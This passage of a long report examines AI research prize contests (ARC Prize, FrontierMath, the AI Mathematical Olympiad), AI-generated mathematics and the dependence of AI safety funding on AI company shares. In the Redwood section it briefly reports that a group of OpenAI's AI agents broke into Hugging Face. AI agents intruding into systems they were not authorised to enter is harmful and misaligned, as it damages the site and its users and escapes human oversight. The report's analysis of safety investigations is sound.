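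DARPA and ARPA-H had expected that winning alone would not get the tools into use, so they set aside another $1.4 million for teams that could get their technology into critical infrastructure. Representatives of the three winners told CyberScoop that they would put most of their prize money into further research or look for ways to sell their systems.

The US government plans to use more prizes. A November 2025 executive order set up the Genesis Mission, a programme to use federal data for AI-driven science, and listed prize competitions as one way to involve companies. The 2026 defence act mentions large research contests in biotechnology. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, looked for precedents among 607 federal contests from 2020 to 2025. It found 44 on AI and data for health and biology, which offered $24.6 million in total, only slightly more than DARPA awarded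 over the two rounds of a single contest.

One of CSET's cases suggests that a prize can move a group to a new subject. A participant in a contest on treatments for pain and addiction said the group had never considered using its technology on opioids, but later set up a whole research programme. This is one successful participant's account, but most contests never collect such evidence. In an earlier brief, CSET recommended government contests on AI safety, explainability and cybersecurity. It calculated that federal prizes from 2010 to 2020 totalled about $243 million, while federal research spending exceeded $1.3 trillion.

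### The ARC Prize

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a set of puzzles in 2019 to test whether a program could work out a rule it had never seen. In June 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, started the ARC Prize for programs that could solve them. Knoop funded it at first, and the foundation that now runs the contest began taking public donations in February 2025.

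Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids. Suppose the first pair starts with one red square in the top row of a three-by-three grid and ends with the whole top row red. In the second pair, a blue square in the bottom row becomes a blue bottom row. The program then gets a grid with one green square in the middle row and should colour the whole row green. Real puzzles have larger grids and often combine several rules. A program gets two tries, and an answer is correct only if every square is right.

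Entrants run their programs on the contest's computers, without internet access, so they cannot call a company's private model. In 2025 the contest allowed them about $0.20 of computing per puzzle. Winners must also publish their code. In 2024 the team with the highest score, MindsAI, chose not to publish and gave up its claim to a prize.

The organisers introduced a harder test each year once the companies' models had begun to catch up:

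| Contest | Best score under the rules | Company models outside the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, first test | 53.5% for the prizewinner, 55.5% for MindsAI | 75.7% and 87.5% for OpenAI's o3 |
| 2025, second test | 24% at $0.20 a puzzle | 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 a puzzle, and 54% for a system built on Gemini 3 Pro at about $30 |
| 2026, third test | Results due on 4 December | Under 1% when the contest opened |

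The 2025 contest offered $700,000 for a score of 85%, the kind of absolute standard that Shieber recommended, but nobody won the prize. OpenAI's o3 had passed 85% on the first test in December 2024, but it could not have won because it was private and used too much computing. The higher of its two scores took 172 times as much computing as the lower.

The companies' lead in 2025 looks smaller once cost is included. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 50% higher than the contest winner but cost 11 times as much per puzzle. The contest and the companies also used different sets of hidden puzzles, so the scores are not exactly comparable. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, describes one of Google's models using the contest's standard numbering of colours while solving a puzzle, though nobody had told it what the numbers meant. This suggests that the model had seen similar puzzles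 in training, which makes its score weaker evidence of how well it handles something new.

The limits on computing encouraged methods that get more out of small models. In 2024 many of the best teams used test-time training. Before answering a puzzle, the program makes altered copies of the puzzle's examples by rotating the grids or swapping the colours, then trains briefly on them. ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". In a refinement loop, a program proposes an answer or a rule, checks it for mistakes and tries again. In the three-by-three puzzle, it might first propose that every square turns red, find that this rule fails on the blue example, and change it.

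The $50,000 best-paper prize went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for a refinement network with only 7 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a typical chatbot has. It scored about 45% on the first test and 8% on the second. Few companies would have started with such a small model, since they were improving their results with much larger ones. Even so, small computing budgets did not keep company researchers from winning. Jolicoeur-Martineau worked at Samsung, and the team with the top score in 2025 came from NVIDIA.

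The ARC Prize seems to have influenced what people wrote more than how many took part. In 2025 the number of papers rose from 47 to 90, while the number of entries stayed about the same. The contest also reached researchers who could not win the money, such as those at OpenAI, which announced o3's score in its own broadcast with the president of the ARC Prize as a guest. The announcement gave OpenAI a respected measure of reasoning and brought industry-wide attention to a contest with about $1 million in prizes.

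o3 was part of a wider effort to make models reason for longer before answering, which OpenAI had begun for mathematics and programming. The prize gave that effort a target and some publicity. By early 2026, The Decoder considered the first two tests effectively saturated, largely because people had built better software to guide the models.

For 2026, the ARC Prize organisers raised the prize money to $2 million and added a third test made of simple video games. A program gets no instructions and has to discover each game's goal. They also introduced prizes during the contest for entrants who had already published their code, the first worth $37,500 (ARC Prize). This lets rivals use a good idea months before the deadline.

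### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI reported in December 2024 that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a new benchmark of very hard mathematics on which earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, had released the benchmark that November. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it, and Epoch kept them secret.

The first public versions of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3, Epoch added a line thanking the company for its support. Few people noticed until mid-January 2025, when a user of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, pointed out that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Carina Hong, a Stanford student, reported that six of the mathematicians had told her they did not know OpenAI would have special access to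 the benchmark, and that most were unsure they would have taken part had they known.

Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. He said Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until around the time o3 launched, and that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train on them.

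Epoch published a fuller account later that month. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch would withhold the solutions to about 50 to check whether a model did suspiciously well on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. It also promised to tell future contributors about funding and access. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%. The result shows why independent tests matter, but it is not evidence of cheating, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power and on a somewhat different set of problems.

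OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath was useful, because hard, original problems are expensive to write and the benchmark became a standard measure of progress in AI mathematics. OpenAI could also have secretly commissioned a private test. The damage came from letting mathematicians and readers believe that no company had a special position. A mathematician who would gladly write a problem to test every company's model might refuse to write one that a single company owns.

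### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

In November 2023, the trading firm XTX Markets launched the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize with a $10 million fund. According to the University of Oxford, $5 million would go to the first publicly shared model capable of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The other half would fund progress prizes. XTX makes its money from mathematical models and hires people who build them, so it had an interest in both the research and the publicity.

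The progress prizes are easier than the olympiad in that each problem needs only a whole-number answer, which a computer can mark, whereas olympiad contestants have to write proofs. Entrants run their programs offline with limited computing power, as in the ARC Prize.

Team Numina, a group that shares its models and data publicly, won the first round in July 2024 by solving 29 of 50 problems. It received $131,072, according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024). The group had taken a model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek and trained it to work through problems in words and short pieces of code. For each problem, the program made dozens of attempts and gave the most common answer.

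That round attracted 1,161 teams. It was the first Kaggle contest for 392 of the entrants, 32 of whom finished in the top 100. Newcomers could start with DeepSeek's model instead of building their own, so entering took little work.

A team from NVIDIA won the second round of the AIMO contest in 2025 by solving 34 of 50 harder problems. In 2026 the contest drew more than 4,000 teams and awarded over $2.5 million, according to *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), a notice from Japan's National Institute of Informatics. That sum is about half of the $5 million grand prize, so XTX had evidently not paid the grand prize by then.

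The companies reached the olympiad standard first, without competing for the prize money. In July 2024, the month of Numina's win, Google's systems scored one point below a gold medal. A year later, models from Google and OpenAI reached gold level (South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*). In 2026 AI systems got full marks, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved (The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*).

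Google's and OpenAI's models were private, so they could not have won XTX's grand prize, and the sum was unlikely to persuade the companies to publish them. Alex Wei, a member of OpenAI's small team, told Scientific American that the company tried for gold in 2025 because results had been improving quickly and "we felt like we had a shot". In November 2025 DeepSeek released a publicly downloadable model that solved five of that year's six olympiad problems. The model met the standard XTX wanted, but DeepSeek had developed it outside the contest.

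XTX's prize was probably most useful to people who had neither a private model nor the money to train one. Every winner had to publish a working method, and teams could build on the previous round. XTX is also the founding donor of Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*, whose first round granted $18 million to 29 projects for software, data and other tools (Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant* (2025)). Mathematicians need such tools, but a contest scored on right answers doesn't reward building them.

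### From school problems to open research problems

By 2026 the olympiad was no longer a difficult target. In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in geometry. In August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Each advance solved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move.

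Navier–Stokes was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, founded by the businessman Landon Clay, had offered $1 million each in 2000. OpenAI said that it did not intend to claim the money, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had started after hearing a rumour that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem: "We were curious if ours could do it too." His account suggests that rivalry with Anthropic, rather than the prize, prompted the work.

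The announcement also started a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, had used OpenAI's products. The company said it had not looked at their data and that the two approaches seemed different, but conceded it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use had helped improve its models. Days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration about the conflict between AI companies' aims and those of mathematicians. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) invited others to sign the declaration.

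OpenAI responded by approaching mathematicians about an advisory group. Martin Hairer, one of its nine members, was anxious to show that the company did not control it. The members are unpaid, and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides their legal and technical help. They have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality rules (Hairer 2026, *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*). The group's first statement advised AI companies not to test advanced mathematical problems on their internal models.

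On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) wrote, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" (AHM, 2026). It called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

### Paying mathematicians to read proofs

Nine days later, the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians "navigate the rapid rise of artificial intelligence". The foundation's money comes from Jim Simons, a mathematician who became rich through a hedge fund. The foundation has supported mathematics for decades, including the development of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

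The $15 million includes both money and resources. OpenAI pledged $5 million and will also supply models and computing. Anthropic also pledged $5 million, but its figure includes computing and access to Claude, according to 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026), a Chinese news report. That leaves about $5 million for the foundation.

Researchers will submit proposals, and the foundation will oversee the awards. The money is for workshops, conferences and other activities in which mathematicians assess AI results, discuss how to use them and develop standards for reviewing them (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026)). Some recipients may also use the companies' tools in other basic sciences.

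Checking whether a proof is correct is only part of this work, and computers can do much of the checking. About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release came with Lean files. But a computer-checked proof can still be very hard for people to follow. Justin Solomon, a computer scientist at MIT, said he had given up on the Navier–Stokes proof within the first few pages. Mathematicians want to know which idea made a proof work, whether it holds under weaker assumptions, and what else it could solve. Finding this out takes someone weeks when the proof is long.

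In September, the advisory group had asked AI companies to pay for people to understand their results, perhaps through summer schools on difficult proofs or research groups that work together for longer. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presents OpenAI's pledge as a response to the criticism, and the timing supports this, but the pledge was also a response to the advisory group's request.

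The fund could still change what mathematicians work on. A young researcher who spends a year explaining a model's proof can't spend that year on her own problem. OpenAI arrived at the October problems by trying about 4,000 and publishing those on which its model succeeded, so most were not chosen because mathematicians needed them solved next. David Spergel, the Simons Foundation's president, insists that mathematicians must lead the discussion of how to use AI. Although mathematicians can decide which results deserve attention, the companies decide how many results arrive and when.

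The fund is easy to defend as a way to speed up research. Mathematicians would have studied the Navier–Stokes proof without being paid, but many of the less famous results might have had no readers. If one of those contains a method that works on other problems, a summer school could spread it years sooner. The foundation's control of the awards also gives critics some protection, because a group that wants to show that a whole class of AI proofs teaches mathematicians very little could apply to the foundation instead of to OpenAI.

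The companies could reduce the burden by changing how they release manuscripts. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, suggested that OpenAI first release the manuscripts with Lean proofs, then publish the others separately and ask for help checking them. That would take mathematicians less time than sorting through everything at once.

The sum is also small for the amount of reading required. If all $15 million went to the 719 manuscripts left after the withdrawals, each would get about $21,000, enough to pay for perhaps three months of a junior researcher's time. OpenAI released the whole collection in a day, and its next model will probably produce more manuscripts.

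## Safety funding that depends on AI company shares, 2021 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are publicly associated with the Simons Foundation's fund for mathematicians, but a grant can also depend on an AI company that isn't named. For example, an Anthropic employee might give shares to a charitable fund, which sells some and passes the cash to a grant-maker. The grant-maker then pays a university group to test Anthropic's models. The group would deal only with the grant-maker, but the size of its grant would depend partly on Anthropic's share price and on what the employee wanted to support.

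Safety funding has been tied to AI company shares since Anthropic's first funding round in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit now called Macroscopic. All four also fund AI safety research. Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Moskovitz through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

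American tax law encourages people to give shares instead of cash. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress' Ire* explains that donors can deduct the shares' full market value from their income and avoid tax on the gain. Suppose an early employee's shares have risen from almost nothing to $10 million. If she sold them and paid 20% tax, she would have $8 million to give. If she gives the shares instead, the charity gets the full $10 million and can usually sell them tax-free. A charity that keeps most of its money in AI shares therefore does so by choice, unless the donor or the company restricts sales.

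### Anthropic's pledges and fund

Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued the pledged shares at $112 billion, an average of $16 billion per founder. Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reported that the company gave three shares for every one that early hires donated, so a $1 million gift became $4 million. Many of the company's 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

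Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation, into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the plan needs stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and the company reached $2.25 trillion, the fund could hold 7% of the company, or $157.5 billion, more than double the initial $75 billion.

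Safety researchers outside Anthropic may receive little of that money. Anthropic said it would keep its own safety research inside the company, and its main example of what the fund might do was to help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it will be less independent than a separate foundation. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Founders and employees seem a likelier source of safety grants, but nobody knows how much they will give to safety rather than to causes such as global health or animal welfare.

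Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has talked of roughly $40 billion a year in new giving from AI wealth (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The figure comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets, and assumed that donors would spend 10% of them a year. At 5%, they would give about $18.5 billion a year. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", so even the lower rate may be optimistic.

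### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation already owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake that Olson valued at about $130 billion, and it can appoint the company's board.

The foundation makes its safety grants through a programme called AI resilience, which covers biological and cyber threats, model safety, and AI's effects on young people. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under this programme, or about 0.1% of the value of its stake. By 1 November it had not published a list of recipients and had no application process for safety researchers, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

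The foundation has been more open about its other grants. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets and described some of the projects. In October, *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) named 163 community groups, arts organisations and news outlets that would share $50 million in unrestricted grants, with no requirement to use OpenAI's products. The delay over the safety grants may be only administrative, since the foundation has publicly named just three people on its AI resilience staff. But until it publishes the list, outsiders cannot check whether it funds research that might embarrass OpenAI.

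A researcher who uses the foundation's money to find a fault in OpenAI's models is in effect working for an owner of the company. That could help get the fault fixed, because the foundation can replace the company's directors. But it is a poor way to check OpenAI's safety claims for the public, because bad results would reduce the value of the foundation's main asset.

### How few funders there are

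Manifund's bulletin estimates what each of the main safety funders gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mainly Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Donors it advises |
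| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Its own funds, and it also invests in companies |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Seven others | About $32 million | About $138 million | Various, including Schmidt |

On these figures, Coefficient provided about 72% of the money in 2025. Funders backed by the four investors from Anthropic's first round, including Schmidt's science foundation, provided about 85%, so most safety researchers who wanted a large grant had to ask a funder backed by one of these investors. That 85% did not necessarily all come from Anthropic shares, which were not then traded on a stock exchange.

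Coefficient's share should fall to about 54% in 2026 as other funders grow. The $1 billion covers all its work on catastrophic risks, including some outside AI, so the true share may be lower. But Moskovitz is also funding $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, which the table lists separately. Some money also appears twice in the table because one funder gives through another.

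Few people decide where AI safety funding goes. Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked as AI safety grant-makers, directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Grant-makers also move between funders. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation hired Michael Belinsky, who had run Schmidt's AI safety programme. It had already hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on disease.

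Manifund also runs Trace, a database that in 2026 covered about $2.8 billion in grants made since 2003 by more than 700 funders. Most of these funders are small, so the long list makes the field look less concentrated than it is. Manifund last updated most of Trace's sources in late August 2026, used AI to assign most of the subject labels, and guessed totals for funders that publish none. Trace also has large gaps. For one fund, it lists individual grants for only 9% of the estimated $47 million. Coefficient's own public list, one of Trace's sources, omits a $160 million grant that Coefficient announced in July.

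### What Coefficient and Good Ventures disclose

Coefficient's largest source of money is Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. A spokesperson told *The New York Times* that in 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit so that they would not profit personally. The spokesperson did not name the non-profit. Outsiders cannot tell whether future safety grants will depend on Anthropic's share price without knowing who controls the non-profit, how many shares it holds and what it will fund.

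In October 2026 Coefficient published a clearer policy on its newer investments. It sometimes buys shares in AI and biosecurity companies whose work it wants to support. According to Manifund, Coefficient and Good Ventures now give those shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets. Coefficient wants to make grants on AI policy without having a financial interest in the companies that AI policy would affect.

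This is a good safeguard for those investments, because Coefficient loses no money if a policy it supports hurts the company. It would be more reassuring if Coefficient also said what happened to the Anthropic stake. A funder that holds no AI shares can still depend on donors who do. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient said it was preparing for even larger growth in 2027 and 2028, and expected the AI boom to drive a surge of giving. Smith described Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives. Berger told him that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but its staff know that much of the new money may come from people at Anthropic.

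### What a fall in share prices would do

A foundation's exposure to AI shares is easy to calculate:

loss = share of the endowment in AI companies × fall in their price

If AI shares make up 60% of a foundation's $10 billion endowment and fall by 80%, the endowment loses 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, or $4.8 billion. If the foundation spends 10% of its endowment each year, its annual budget drops from $1 billion to $520 million. With only 20% in AI shares, the endowment would have lost 16%, and the budget would have been $840 million.

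Selling shares early also limits a foundation's possible gains. If AI shares doubled instead, the first foundation would gain $6 billion and the second only $2 billion. Keeping shares is also reasonable because, if AI companies become more valuable as a result of their models becoming more powerful, the dangers probably grow too, and the foundation would have more to spend on reducing them. This argument fails if a serious accident or a new law causes the fall in share prices, because safety researchers would then have more to do while several of their funders lost money.

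Safety groups have suddenly lost a sponsor before. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes non-profits that were counting on grants from the Future Fund when FTX collapsed. Anthropic sells a widely used product and now has to publish audited accounts, so a repeat of FTX's fraud seems unlikely, but its shares could still fall a long way without any fraud.

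The same arithmetic could lead a foundation to avoid certain research. Suppose the foundation with $6 billion in AI shares were considering a $500,000 grant to a legal group that wants AI companies to pay for the harm their models cause. If the group succeeded and the resulting law cut AI share prices by 1%, the foundation would lose $60 million, or 120 times the grant. Most research would never move share prices, and a foundation's staff may never think in these terms. The risk of avoidance is greatest for work on liability, limits on training or a pause, which could reduce the value of every AI company at once.

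### Redwood Research and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. OpenAI brought in two main outside organisations to analyse the breach, including Redwood Research, a safety non-profit that Coefficient had helped to start. Coefficient gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025 and in September 2026 described a grant of more than $70 million over two years.

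Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued from this case that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Investigators whose funders grow richer when AI shares rise may hesitate to publish findings that would make those shares fall.

This worry is reasonable for future investigations but applies less to Redwood. The $36 million came a year before Anthropic listed, from a funder whose money came mainly from a Facebook fortune. A donor with Anthropic shares might also gain from a damaging report about OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, unless it scared investors away from AI altogether. Redwood had a more immediate reason for caution, because OpenAI had chosen it and controlled its access to the evidence. There is no sign that Redwood softened its analysis for either reason.

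Berger drew the opposite lesson, saying that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support" and that government safety institutes had struggled to keep their staff. Without Coefficient's money, OpenAI might have had to investigate its own agents alone or hire a commercial firm that wanted more of its business.

### Funders who support critics

Tallinn is the strongest counterexample to the fear that investors will protect their shares. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists speed limits on AI, liability laws, committees with a veto and off-switches among his priorities, any of which could reduce an AI company's value. His fund has also announced an inducement prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections that AI companies have not asked for. The companies would check one another's security under independent supervision before releasing new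 models. Tallinn will pay at least $5 million of the prize.

Astralis avoids the most obvious conflicts by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. It says no single donor dominates its pooled fund. It is considering grants for oversight of AI companies and expects to give about $100 million in total in 2026, enough to offer some researchers an alternative to Coefficient. Its donors may still own AI shares, as almost anyone with a broad stock market fund now does, but they have much less at stake than a founder.

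Longer unrestricted grants also help. In 2025, Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, which trains people for safety work, a three-year grant of $25.6 million. BlueDot can displease Coefficient in the first year without losing the second year's money, although it will eventually need a renewal.

Refusing all money connected with AI would leave safety researchers with much less. In 2025 Coefficient alone gave about 40 times the original $10 million of the AI companies' joint AI Safety Fund. The joint fund named no new recipients in the first ten months of 2026, and Manifund thinks it is winding down. American government agencies offer awards of about $1.5 million each for university research on the control and reliability of AI, but these last only a year. Researchers who need to pay staff for several years often have no practical alternative to a funder with a conflict of interest.

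### Effects observed so far

Heavy dependence on a few funders is well documented, as is the damage FTX's collapse did to its grantees. Expected AI wealth has also affected plans, though most of it has not yet arrived. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for such work.

There is also evidence that safety funders act on what recipients say in public. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) withdrew a grant recommendation because the researcher had made statements it called "contrary to the values of SFF". The organisation that runs its grant rounds says it does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably coarsen public debate about AI. Nothing suggests that share prices played a part. But researchers who depend on a few funders have good reason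 to be careful about what they say publicly, whatever those funders care about.

No public evidence shows that a funder has rejected a project to protect AI valuations, or that a grantee has buried a result for that reason. It is too early to expect much evidence, because most of the Anthropic money cannot move until 2027. A useful test would compare how much each funder gives to work on liability, limits on training and company oversight before and after its donors start giving large amounts of AI shares. Trace could supply some of the figures if its subject labels were more reliable.

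Even a complete list of grants would miss the projects that funders turned down. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research rather than through applications, so there may not even be a rejection letter on record for a project that its staff never suggest.
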